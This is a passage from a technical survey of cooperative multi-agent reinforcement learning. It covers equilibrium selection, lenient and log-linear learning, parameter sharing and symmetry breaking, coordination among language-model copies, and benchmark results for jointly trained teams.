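Hysteretic Q-learning, a compromise that Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses the learning rate α when a reward exceeds the agent's estimate and a smaller rate β when it falls short. If β is a tenth of α, agent 1's estimates in the ordinary climbing game settle near 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c against a random partner, so agent 1 prefers a. When the reward for (b, b) is noisy, the estimate for b rises to about 6.1, nearly level with a. If the pair settles on b, its estimate climbs to about 12.7, which is higher than any reward for a, so the agents have no reason to switch.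 A larger β would correct that inflated estimate, but it would also bring back the original problem, since agent 2 prefers c to a once β exceeds a seventh of α.

*Lenient* learning makes the agent forgiving at first and strict later, on the assumption that partners make most of their mistakes early. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has its own temperature T(a), which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays that action. A reward above the current estimate always counts. A lower one counts only with probability

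1 − exp(−1/(θT(a))),

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent uses 2% of low rewards at the start and 63% after about 780 plays of the action. If leniency ends before the partners have become competent, the averages mislead the agent again. If it lasts too long, lucky draws do.

The settings that worked best for Wei and Luke fit this trade-off. They chose θ = 10 million for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 when (b, b) was noisy and 10 when every cell was. With these settings, an agent reaches the 63% mark after roughly 4,000, 2,200 and 1,200 plays of an action, respectively. So a user has to know something about the noise before choosing θ. Lenient learning ranked first of seven methods on the fully noisy climbing game, but Wei and Luke note that no existing method solved that game completely.

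Recursive FMQ, the best performer in the table, also records how often an action's highest reward occurs. If a reward of 14 is rare, the agent moves its estimate for that action back towards the average. But the method works only for one-shot games.

Noise impairs learning more in larger groups. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to four agents and made the payoff of the mediocre equilibrium random. The success rate of plain Q-learning fell from 100% to 6%, and that of hysteretic Q-learning from 100% to 14%. Recursive FMQ stayed just above 90%. They also tried a short sequential game with a penalty of 100 for miscoordination and a noisy payoff for the safe route. Hysteretic learners found the best route in 39% of runs, plain Q-learners in 12% and distributed Q-learners in none.

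### Separating luck from the partner's choice

All these agents have to guess whether a low reward came from chance or from the partner's action. An agent that sees its partner's actions during training can instead average out chance within each cell of the payoff table, then assume that its partner will choose the action that leads to the best cell.

Claus and Boutilier tested an optimistic rule in which joint-action learners valued each action by its highest possible payoff. In the penalty game with k = −10, the agents did badly because actions a and c both have a highest payoff of 10, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. When Claus and Boutilier multiplied each action's highest payoff by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, the pair reached a best joint action every time.

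Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht introduced in 2023, applies the optimistic idea to neural networks. A network called the critic learns the expected return Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) of each joint action in state s. Each agent's policy then shifts towards actions with a high value of

max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. In the noisy climbing game an accurate critic would value (b, b) at 7, so a would keep its lead. The optimism is reasonable because all agents want the same outcome. But the critic needs everybody's actions during training, and the number of combinations in the maximum grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ties between equally good joint actions also remain a problem unless something else breaks them.

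### Log-linear learning

Another approach keeps some randomness permanently and uses it to leave bad equilibria. In log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one agent at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. The agent picks each action aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(u(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/T). It responds to its partners' current actions, so it never averages over their past exploration. It needs to know the reward each of its actions would yield against theirs.

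In a common-payoff game, the share of time that the agents spend at joint action a approaches

π(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Σₐ′ exp(u(a′)/T).

To see why, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's part. The probability of moving from a to a′ is (1/n) exp(u(a′)/T)/Z, where n is the number of agents and Z adds up exp(u/T) over agent i's options. The reverse move has the same Z, because the other agents' actions are the same. Therefore

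exp(u(a)/T) × P(a → a′) = exp(u(a′)/T) × P(a′ → a).

If the agents visit joint actions in proportion to exp(u/T), they move from a to a′ as often as they move back, so the proportions stay constant.

In the matching game with payoffs of 10 and 6, the better equilibrium is exp(4/T) times as likely as the worse one, or about 55 times at T = 1. Lowering the temperature improves these odds but slows the escape from the worse equilibrium, (B, B). To leave it, one agent has to switch first and receive 0 instead of 6, which it does with probability 1/(1 + exp(6/T)). About half the time, it then switches back before its partner follows.

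| Temperature | Long-run share of time at (A, A) | Average number of revisions from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 43 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 810 |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 326,000 |
| 0.25 | 99.99999% | 53 billion |

In the climbing game, log-linear learners can avoid the −30 cells. From (b, b), they can move through payoffs of 6 and 5 to a payoff of 0 at (a, c). Agent 2 can then switch to a and earn 11. The waiting time grows roughly like exp(7/T), where 7 is the drop from the payoff at (b, b) to the lowest payoff on this route.

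In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024, revised January 2026), Zhang, Zardini and colleagues extend such rules to sequential games with a fixed number of steps. For every state and step, a critic estimates the value of each joint action, including the rewards that follow. The agents then apply log-linear learning to these values as if they were the payoffs of a one-shot game. At the last step the values are just the rewards, so the one-shot result applies directly. Once behaviour there has stabilised, the values one step earlier converge too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a shared reward, the long-run policy is a best joint policy as the noise goes to zero.

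In one test by Zhang and colleagues, two players must dig for treasure at the same place. The first place yields 1 and then 0.5, and the second yields nothing and then 2. Over 100 runs, the players came to choose the second place almost always. The test is mild, though, because players who fail to match in the first step can still earn 1 in the second, so leaving the worse equilibrium means accepting 1 instead of 1.5. Even at the very low noise level used in the test, players should escape in only about 600 revisions once the critic is accurate.

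The guarantee requires a shared reward. In a two-step stag hunt, each player earned 3.75 if both hunted the stag throughout and 1 if both hunted hares, and log-linear learning settled on hares. If both players had received the *sum* of the two payoffs, the theorem would imply that they end up hunting the stag. The results also concern only the limit of infinite time, and Zhang and colleagues give no convergence rate. Their agents have to observe each other's actions and store a value for every joint action.

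### Basins of attraction

Most current methods use policy gradients, so each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. Without lasting noise, the agents' initial policies largely determine which equilibrium they reach. The set of initial policies that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*.

In the matching game, if the agents play A with probabilities p and q, the gradients are 16q − 6 for p and 16p − 6 for q. The sum p + q therefore grows if it starts above 3/4 and shrinks if it starts below. The agents converge to the worse equilibrium from every starting point with p + q < 3/4. These points make up 28% of the square of possible starts.

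Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, a paper from May 2026, try to enlarge the basin of a preferred equilibrium. They use Meta-MAPG, an existing method that adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. One accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later learning, and the other for how it affects its partners' learning. On a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, the share that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. To separate the two corrections, Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each variant 100 times in the stag hunt and in an iterated prisoner's dilemma:

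| Method | Stag hunt, cooperative runs | Iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With partner-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

Their theorem guarantees convergence within a ball around the target equilibrium. The ball grows if the correction pulls agents near the target towards it. The actual basin can be much larger than the ball, so the theorem alone does not explain the growth they observed. They did not directly measure whether the correction had this pull, but in the stag hunt the first correction mostly pointed close to the cooperative corner. They also prove that the agents converge to the original equilibrium if they phase out the correction after entering the region of guaranteed convergence. Otherwise, the correction can leave them slightly off it.

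Both games give the players separate payoffs, and there is reason to doubt that the gain carries over to a shared reward. In the matching game the expected payoff equals 3.75 + 16(p − 3/8)(q − 3/8). If each agent anticipates one small learning step by its partner, the corrections to p and q are proportional to p − 3/8 and q − 3/8 respectively. The agents then move faster away from the line p + q = 3/4, on whichever side they started, but the line itself does not move. An agent with its own payoff can gain by steering a partner who would otherwise pursue something else, but under a shared reward the partner is already trying to raise the same payoff.

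Shcherbinin and colleagues also tested neural policies, including in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where neither cook can make soup alone. Across 25 runs per method, every method had a median score of zero. The partner-learning correction had the highest average, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary gradient, but nearly all of that average came from a single run that scored 117.

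## What happens when all agents run the same policy

Each learner in the previous section had its own policy. Many teams instead train one policy that every agent runs, which is called parameter sharing. Twenty robots then need one neural network instead of twenty, and each robot's experience improves the behaviour of all of them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) reports that parameter sharing makes training times tractable for large teams, but that its benefit depends heavily on the environment. The agents in the language-model team Avalon-M1 also share weights.

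Agents that run the same policy can still act differently, because they often observe different things. But two agents with the same observations must choose each action with the same probability. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes parameter sharing as a constraint θ₁ = … = θₙ on the parameters of the agents' policies. Game theorists call a joint policy *symmetric* if interchangeable agents all follow the same policy. If the best joint policy is not symmetric, training under this constraint cannot find it.

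### Two taxis and a coin toss

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the cost with another version of their game with two self-driving taxis, here called Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work, and each taxi can serve only one group:

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

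If Auto drives to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q, the expected payoff is

u(p, q) = 1 + p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The taxis do best by splitting up, which earns 2. A shared policy forces p = q, so the payoff becomes 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. The best shared policy is therefore a coin toss, which sends both taxis to the same place half the time.

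The loss can be much larger in bigger teams. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. The best shared policy is again a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten. The probability falls this low because the example fixes which agents belong to each half. If any five–five split counted, ten coin tosses would succeed about 25% of the time.

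The best shared policy can also be almost optimal. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that receive a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, and 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. For small ε, the best shared policy is for everyone to choose a, which earns only ε less than the maximum.

### Why retraining one agent does not help

The coin toss is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove that the same is true of every locally optimal symmetric joint policy in a common-payoff game, provided the agents that share a policy are interchangeable, meaning that payoffs stay the same when they trade places. "Locally optimal" means that no small change raises the payoff if the agents' policies stay equal. The conclusion is stronger than this assumption because it also rules out gains from large changes by one agent.

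The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the payoff from u to u′ by switching to some action a. Now let all k agents that share its policy switch to a with a small probability ε each, and otherwise act as before. The new payoff is

(1 − ε)ᵏ u + kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ u′ + (terms in which two or more agents switch).

The probability of exactly one switch is proportional to ε, while the probability of several is proportional to ε². With ten agents and ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 9.1% and 0.4%. A small enough ε makes the effect of simultaneous switches negligible, however bad they are, so the payoff rises. Since all k agents changed their policies in the same way, the original policy was not locally optimal.

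For example, if both taxis drive to work with probability 0.3, they earn 1.42 on average. Either taxi could raise this to 1.7 by always driving to work while the other keeps its policy. If both made this switch, they would earn only 1. But if each makes it independently with probability 0.1, exactly one switches 18% of the time and both switch 1% of the time, so the average payoff rises to 1.466.

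Training a shared policy to a local optimum therefore finds an equilibrium, the first of the three tasks. By the theorem, a developer cannot then raise the payoff by letting one agent leave the shared policy and training it further while the others stay fixed. For example, if Mobile tosses a coin, Auto earns 1.5 wherever it goes, so at least two agents have to change together to raise the payoff.

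Small errors in the model weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the agents' true payoffs differ from the assumed ones by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating. A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes each agent can shift a little probability onto any single action. A robot controller that samples its movements from a normal distribution cannot do that. Developers of neural policies also often cannot tell how close a policy is to a local optimum.

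### When several agents change at once

The taxi payoff can also be written as

u(p, q) = 1.5 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If either probability is 1/2, changing the other doesn't affect the payoff. But if Auto moves to 0.6 and Mobile to 0.4, the payoff rises to 1.52, and if both move to 0.6, it falls to 1.48. The coin toss is therefore a saddle point. It is the best symmetric policy, but some nearby asymmetric policies are better.

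A second theorem from Emmons and colleagues establishes when this happens. In a *non-degenerate* common-payoff game, a locally optimal symmetric joint policy is also locally optimal among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. A game is non-degenerate if none of its equilibria is degenerate, which can happen in two ways:

- A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two agents are indifferent between their own action and some alternative.
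- An equilibrium with randomising is degenerate if the randomising makes no difference: whatever actions the others draw, each agent is indifferent among the actions it mixes.

The next game shows why the theorem needs this condition. Two agents earn 1 if at least one of them plays a, 1 + ε if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. The best shared policy is deterministic, with both agents playing a. But neither agent lowers the payoff by switching away from a on its own, so if one shifts a little probability to b and the other to c, the payoff rises. In a non-degenerate game, at most one agent is indifferent at a deterministic equilibrium. When several agents make small changes together, the losses from those that do worse by deviating alone then outweigh any gains from new combinations of actions.

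Agents can improve on an unstable optimum, but it is also fragile. Emmons and colleagues took randomly generated games with unstable optima and changed each agent's payoffs by a tiny amount in the most damaging way. They then let all agents switch to their best responses at the same time. The average payoff fell by 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game. In the taxi game, if both taxis very slightly preferred "work", both would go there and the payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.

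### Unstable optima in random games

To see how common such optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions. In a *random game*, each payoff is a random number between −100 and 100 and depends only on how many players choose each action. In a *coordination game*, payoffs are positive if everyone chooses the same action and negative otherwise.

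They searched for the best symmetric policy of each game 20 times from random starting points. Ten runs used a standard optimisation method (SLSQP), and ten used the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions that do better than average become more common. Since finding the true optimum is NP-hard, they used the best of the 20 results as the yardstick. These are the figures for the smallest and largest games, with the SLSQP result before the replicator result:

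| | Random, 2 players, 2 actions | Random, 5 players, 5 actions | Coordination, 2 players, 2 actions | Coordination, 5 players, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy found is unstable | 36% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| A single run finds it | 92% / 93% | 31% / 30% | 59% / 58% | 25% / 24% |
| At least one of ten runs finds it | 100% / 100% | 91% / 87% | 99% / 100% | 92% / 90% |

Across all sizes, between 36% and 60% of random games had an unstable optimum. The lowest success rate for ten runs was 87%, which is a slight overestimate because the same ten runs contributed to the benchmark.

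The coordination games are stable, but their best equilibrium is hard to find. There is an equilibrium for each action, in which everyone plays that action, so a game with five actions has at least five local optima. A single run found the best one about a quarter of the time, not much more often than picking an action at random would. Restarting the search can remedy this with little compute in such small games. But the percentages come from games with random payoffs, and Emmons and colleagues did not test sequential tasks.

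### Several equally good solutions

Subtracting 1 from every taxi payoff gives the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use this game to examine two standard techniques in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. As with the taxis, a shared policy falls short of the best payoff, earning at most 0.5 on average. Two separate policies trained by stochastic gradients reach 1, because random fluctuations push them off the saddle point.

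The other technique, value decomposition, learns a value Qᵢ for each agent's own actions and combines these values into an estimate of the team's reward. The combination must ensure that a joint action is best for the team exactly when every agent's part in it has the highest Qᵢ. Each agent can then choose its action without consulting the others.

Fu and colleagues prove that no such combination can represent the XOR game. The joint actions (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both best, so each agent would have to value its two actions equally. But then (1, 1) and (2, 2) would also be rated best, although they earn nothing. Using separate parameters for each agent's values does not fix this.

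An inaccurate estimate can still lead to a good choice. When Fu and colleagues let three value-decomposition methods learn from their own play, all three correctly valued one of the two best joint actions, even though their estimates for other cells could be far off. But the methods failed in Bridge, a longer version of the problem. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, so one has to wait for the other. The best possible score is −0.48. Separate policies reached it in all three runs, a shared policy averaged −0.64, and the value-decomposition methods QMIX and QPLEX averaged −1.18 and −1.48.

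### Agent numbers and different observations

Training a separate policy for each agent loses the pooled experience that makes sharing attractive. A common compromise is to keep one network and add the agent's number to its input. A single policy can then send taxi 1 to work and taxi 2 home, which earns a reward of 2. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that parameter sharing with such an indicator can converge to optimal policies.

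In Bridge, the numbered policy also scored −0.48. Fu and colleagues then compared the three approaches on ten maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark. These are the median win rates on four of them:

| Map | Shared policy | Shared policy with agent number | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 35.3% | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 86.5% | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 79.9% | 88.3% | 11.4% |
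| MMM2 | 92.3% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

Giving the shared policy each agent's number helped on nine of the ten maps, by more than 40 points on two and by about 10 or less on the others. The gain is often small, probably because units in different positions already see different things. Separate policies did worse than the numbered policy on every map, and worse than the plain shared policy on seven. Fu and colleagues suspect that the extra parameters hurt training in bigger teams.

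Including each agent's number in the input lets agents specialise, but training may still not find a specialised solution. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to feeding agent numbers and observations into the same network, where updates that help one agent interfere with another's. It uses a second network to generate separate weights for each agent from that agent's number.

Another option is to share parameters only within groups. Emmons and colleagues imagine four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. Guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two neighbouring ones. Each corner scores 2 points if its guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can't get drink. If all four butlers share one policy, they do best when they each hold drink with probability 59%, which earns an expected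 6.63 points out of 8. If each diagonal pair has its own policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which earns all 8.

This approach still requires choosing the right groups. Christianos and colleagues form them automatically from the agents' abilities and goals, which would presumably put four identical butlers together. Similar agents are good candidates for pooling experience, but they may also be the ones that need to act differently. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, assign two agents to the same type if they can trade places, with suitable relabelling, without changing how any joint policy scores. They show that a team with one reward can contain several types, so sharing a reward doesn't make agents interchangeable.

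Private observations can break the symmetry only partly. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots need a resource that is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each robot has high or low need with equal probability and observes only its own. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared policy is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high and cautious otherwise, which gives the team an expected reward of 5.04. The paper's appendix gives 4.28, which does not match the payoffs it describes. If only robot 1 is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the expected reward is 5.25.

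### Random numbers as a tie-breaker

Agents that have no numbers to tell them apart can draw random ones, provided that they can see each other's. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a method in which every agent draws a number at each step and broadcasts it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent's network ignores teammates ranked below it. In the XOR game, this method succeeded every time. Six standard methods succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions and never when each agent took its most likely action. Ordinary random noise inside the network gave the same poor results, since noise without a common ranking does not determine which agent does what.

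Letting the agents act in a fixed order, so that each sees the earlier choices, also solved the game. But someone first has to assign the order, which amounts to numbering the agents.

The method has trouble in larger games that reward only a perfect division of labour. With five agents that must choose five different actions, random play succeeds 3.8% of the time, and Patil and colleagues could not get training to converge. In a food-collection task, removing the ranking made little difference because agents in different places already saw different things.

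### Language models in different roles

In a team of language models, the prompt usually breaks the symmetry. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system in which one model plays five roles, including planner and searcher, with different instructions for each. Five separate models would need about five times the memory. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework, lets developers use one model for all roles, one per group of roles, or one per role.

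*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single policy shared by all roles with a separate policy for each role. In one workflow, three voters solve a problem independently and an aggregator produces the final answer. On mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, separate policies reached 51% accuracy and the shared policy reached 47%. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 68% and 59%, and with 0.6 billion there was almost no difference.

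The role prompts already allow the shared policy to behave differently in each role, so the gap need not come from a symmetry constraint. Zeng and colleagues traced much of it to the training procedure, which averages the loss over the length of each output. The aggregator's short answers therefore disproportionately influenced the shared weights, and the voters learned slowly. When they reweighted the roles by output length in the 1.7-billion-parameter case, the shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak, although they trained each configuration only once.

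Without assigned roles, copies of a model can choose the same action when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models play one-shot games with a copy of itself. The copies could not communicate and were told only that the other player was the same model. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Many models did well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, which means they chose the same action more often than they would have by choosing at random.

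GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different actions. Two copies with identical inputs cannot beat the best symmetric policy on average, so their inputs must have differed. A likely difference is the player number, since one copy was Player 1 and the other was Player 2.

Predicting a teammate's choice does not solve the coordination problem when the teammate is a copy of the agent. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that such predictions reproduce the agent's own uncertainty about which of several equally attractive targets to choose. In its method, each agent instead works out a division of labour from the scene, and this outperformed the other methods in every setting tested.

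## How close jointly trained teams come to the best joint policy

When one developer trains a whole team together, the agents learn with the partners they will have, so incompatible conventions are not a problem. The team can still score below the best joint policy, either because it settled on a suboptimal equilibrium or because training stalled before reaching any equilibrium. In several of the cases with an identifiable cause, one agent could have raised the reward by changing only its own policy, so the team was not at an equilibrium.

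### Retraining one agent at a time

The developer can find out which kind of failure occurred by using the equilibrium check that Albrecht and colleagues describe, retraining each agent of the trained team in turn while its teammates stay frozen. If retraining one agent raises the reward, the team was not at an equilibrium, and optimisation failed. If the reward rises only when several agents change together, the team was at an equilibrium but not the best one, and selection failed.

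For example, suppose two teams each earn a steady reward of 6. The first plays (B, B) in the matching game, so its whole shortfall of 4 is a selection failure. The second plays (b, c) in the climbing game, where agent 2 can raise the reward to 7 by switching from c to b. After that, neither agent can improve the reward alone, although (a, a) gives 11. So 1 point of the second team's shortfall of 5 is an optimisation failure, and the other 4 are a selection failure.

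This split can depend on which agent the developer retrains first, because different orders can lead to different equilibria. A failure to improve is weaker evidence than an improvement, since the retraining may have gone badly. Showing that selection failed requires finding a better joint policy, or at least proving that one exists.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

The reward curve, which plots the team's score during training, goes flat in both cases. It also looks the same whether the agents explore too little or misjudge what they find. Suppose an agent could raise the team's average reward by 1 by switching to another action. If it never tries that action, the curve stays flat. If it does try it, but its teammates' behaviour makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 10, the curve may stay just as flat until the agent has tried each action about 800 times, which is when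 the difference reaches twice its standard error.

A developer can distinguish weak exploration from poor credit assignment by checking how often the agent tried the better action and what value it assigned to that action. Few trials suggest weak exploration, while many trials with a wrong value suggest poor credit assignment. Freezing the teammates also removes the noise from their exploration, so an agent that could not learn to switch to the better action in the full team may learn it easily during the test.

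Weak exploration can also cause selection failures. If two agents at (B, B) each try A 5% of the time, they try it together only once in 400 plays on average. Relative overgeneralisation can produce the same plateau even when the agents explore a lot.

### Small planning problems

Planners have found optimal or near-optimal joint policies for some small Dec-POMDPs, so other methods can be compared with those policies. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) tests a form of iterated best response on several of these problems. Iterated best response improves one agent's policy while the others stay fixed, then moves on to the next agent, much like the retraining test.

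As with policy gradients, the starting point can determine which equilibrium such a planner reaches. In their example, two agents earn 2 if both play a, 6 if both play b, and −10 if they differ. Best responses lead to the equilibrium worth 2 if both agents start by playing a with probability above 4/7, and to the one worth 6 if both start below 4/7.

Sinha and colleagues make two changes. First, the planner initially maximises

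(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

instead of the average reward E[R]. A larger λ gives more weight to the best outcomes. In the example, an agent whose partner plays a with probability 0.9 switches to b once λ exceeds about 0.55, and the pair then reaches 6. The planner later lowers λ to zero, so that lucky draws do not distort the final policy. Second, each update only mixes some of the new best response into the old policy. If it replaced the old policy completely, the agents would stop randomising after one round. Some situations would then never arise, and the planner would have no reason to choose good actions for them.

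Three of the test problems require the agents to act together:

- In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and decide when to open a door.
- In Box Pushing, each agent can push a small box alone, but the more valuable large box moves only if both push at once.
- In Mars Rovers, some sites need one rover and others need two rovers drilling at the same time.

These are the total rewards over 50 steps:

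| Problem | Best earlier result | Plain best responses | New method, two memory states | New method, three or four memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 81.0 | −100.0 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Box Pushing | 1,209.8 | 404.0 | 1,192.5 | 1,204.5 |
| Mars Rovers | 129.0 | 88.2 | 126.4 | 127.2 |

With two memory states per agent, the new method falls 33% short of the best earlier result in Dec-Tiger, but only 1.4% short in Box Pushing and 2% in Mars Rovers. These figures favour the method because Sinha and colleagues tuned its settings for each problem and took the best of five starts. The earlier results are also not always optimal. Over 20 steps of Dec-Tiger, the new method reached 31.6 with three memory states, beating the best earlier result of 29.1.

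Part of the gap in Dec-Tiger comes from limited memory. Agents that act only on their current observation still earn 1,113 in Box Pushing and 126 in Mars Rovers, but −81 in Dec-Tiger. But limited memory cannot explain the whole gap. The method scored 69.7 in Dec-Tiger with four memory states, less than with three, and since an agent can ignore its fourth state, the search must have missed a better policy.

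Two agents get the score of −100 under plain best responses if they listen at every step. This is not an equilibrium, because one agent can raise the team's average score by sometimes opening a door while the other keeps listening. In the standard version of Dec-Tiger, the team loses 2 per step when both agents listen, and each sound is correct 85% of the time. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gets 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's. Opening after a single sound therefore earns −7.5 on average. But over three steps, if one agent listens twice and opens a door only when the two sounds agree, while the other always listens, the team averages a total of −0.28, compared with −6 if both listen throughout.

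One agent could therefore have improved the result alone by remembering a single sound. The planner probably failed to find this improvement because it changes an agent's policy one time step at a time. The agent must both remember the first sound and act on it later, and neither change helps without the other. The method's guarantee covers only changes by one agent at one step, so a policy can satisfy it without being an equilibrium.

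The low score for plain best responses in Box Pushing looks more like a failure of equilibrium selection, because an agent gains nothing by going to the large box while its partner is busy with a small one. However, Sinha and colleagues did not check whether these policies were equilibria.

### Larger problems with only an upper bound

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) applies iterated best response to much larger problems. Its planner, IDPP, requires actions and observations to have no randomness, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. Once its teammates' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem without randomness, for which fast planners exist.

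In the traveller problem, two agents cross a grid of roads, some of which may be impassable. An agent discovers this only at the road itself or by watching where its teammate goes. Each agent that reaches its destination earns the team 500, and travel has a cost, so the team cannot earn more than 1,000. In the collecting problem, two agents deliver boxes for 100 each. You and colleagues also ran MCJESP, an earlier planner based on best responses, and MAPPO, a learning method that adapts the widely used PPO algorithm to teams:

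| Problem | Upper bound | IDPP | MCJESP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, smallest | 1,000 | 913 | 874 | 809 |
| Traveller, largest | 1,000 | 873 | 531 | 253 |
| Collecting, smallest | 200 | 184 | 178 | 125 |
| Collecting, largest | 400 | 316 | 237 | 198 |

An exact solver ran out of memory when You and colleagues used it to plan only ten steps. The upper bounds, which are not from the paper, ignore travel costs and the discounting of later rewards, so the true optima are lower. IDPP is therefore at most 13% below the best joint policy in the largest traveller problem and at most 21% below it in the largest collecting problem.

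IDPP and MCJESP are both designed to find a Nash equilibrium, but their scores on the largest traveller problem differ by more than 300 points. They may have reached different equilibria, or MCJESP may not have reached one. It had only one second to plan each part of an agent's policy, so its best responses were approximate. You et al. expect that more planning time could improve its results.

MAPPO's low scores also look like an optimisation failure. Its agents completed the task in most runs but took longer, which lowers the discounted reward. An agent on a needlessly long route can usually raise the shared reward by shortening it, even if its teammate changes nothing. The comparison is uneven, however, because the planners had a full model of each problem and MAPPO had to learn from 10,000 episodes.

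### From StarCraft to a wider set of tasks

PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), it performed about as well as more specialised methods on four cooperative benchmarks, including StarCraft combat, with little tuning. Zarov and colleagues recall in their account of Avalon-M1 that, on StarCraft, even independent PPO learners with shared parameters and only a team reward matched methods that estimate individual contributions. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, a team that wins 97% of its battles on a map could gain at most three percentage points from a better equilibrium.

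StarCraft teams fight scripted opponents, however, and many cooperative tasks have none. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven methods on tasks without opponents. In the foraging tasks, collecting all the food scores 1. MAPPO and QMIX, a value-decomposition method, stand for the two most common approaches:

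| Task | Best average score | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid, 2 agents | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, 11 × 11 grid, 3 agents | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Foraging, 30 × 30 grid, 7 agents | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smallest map | 27.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 0 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 488 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |
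| Cooperative Pong | 200 | 13 | 200 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −494 | −494 | −3,462 |

MAPPO was among the four most consistent methods, but it failed on some tasks that other methods handled well. Three methods that add incentives to explore had done well on StarCraft or simulated football, but they mostly fell behind the standard methods here. Value decomposition got worse as teams grew. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, QPLEX, a value decomposition method, had the best score of all eleven methods with four agents and the worst with eight.

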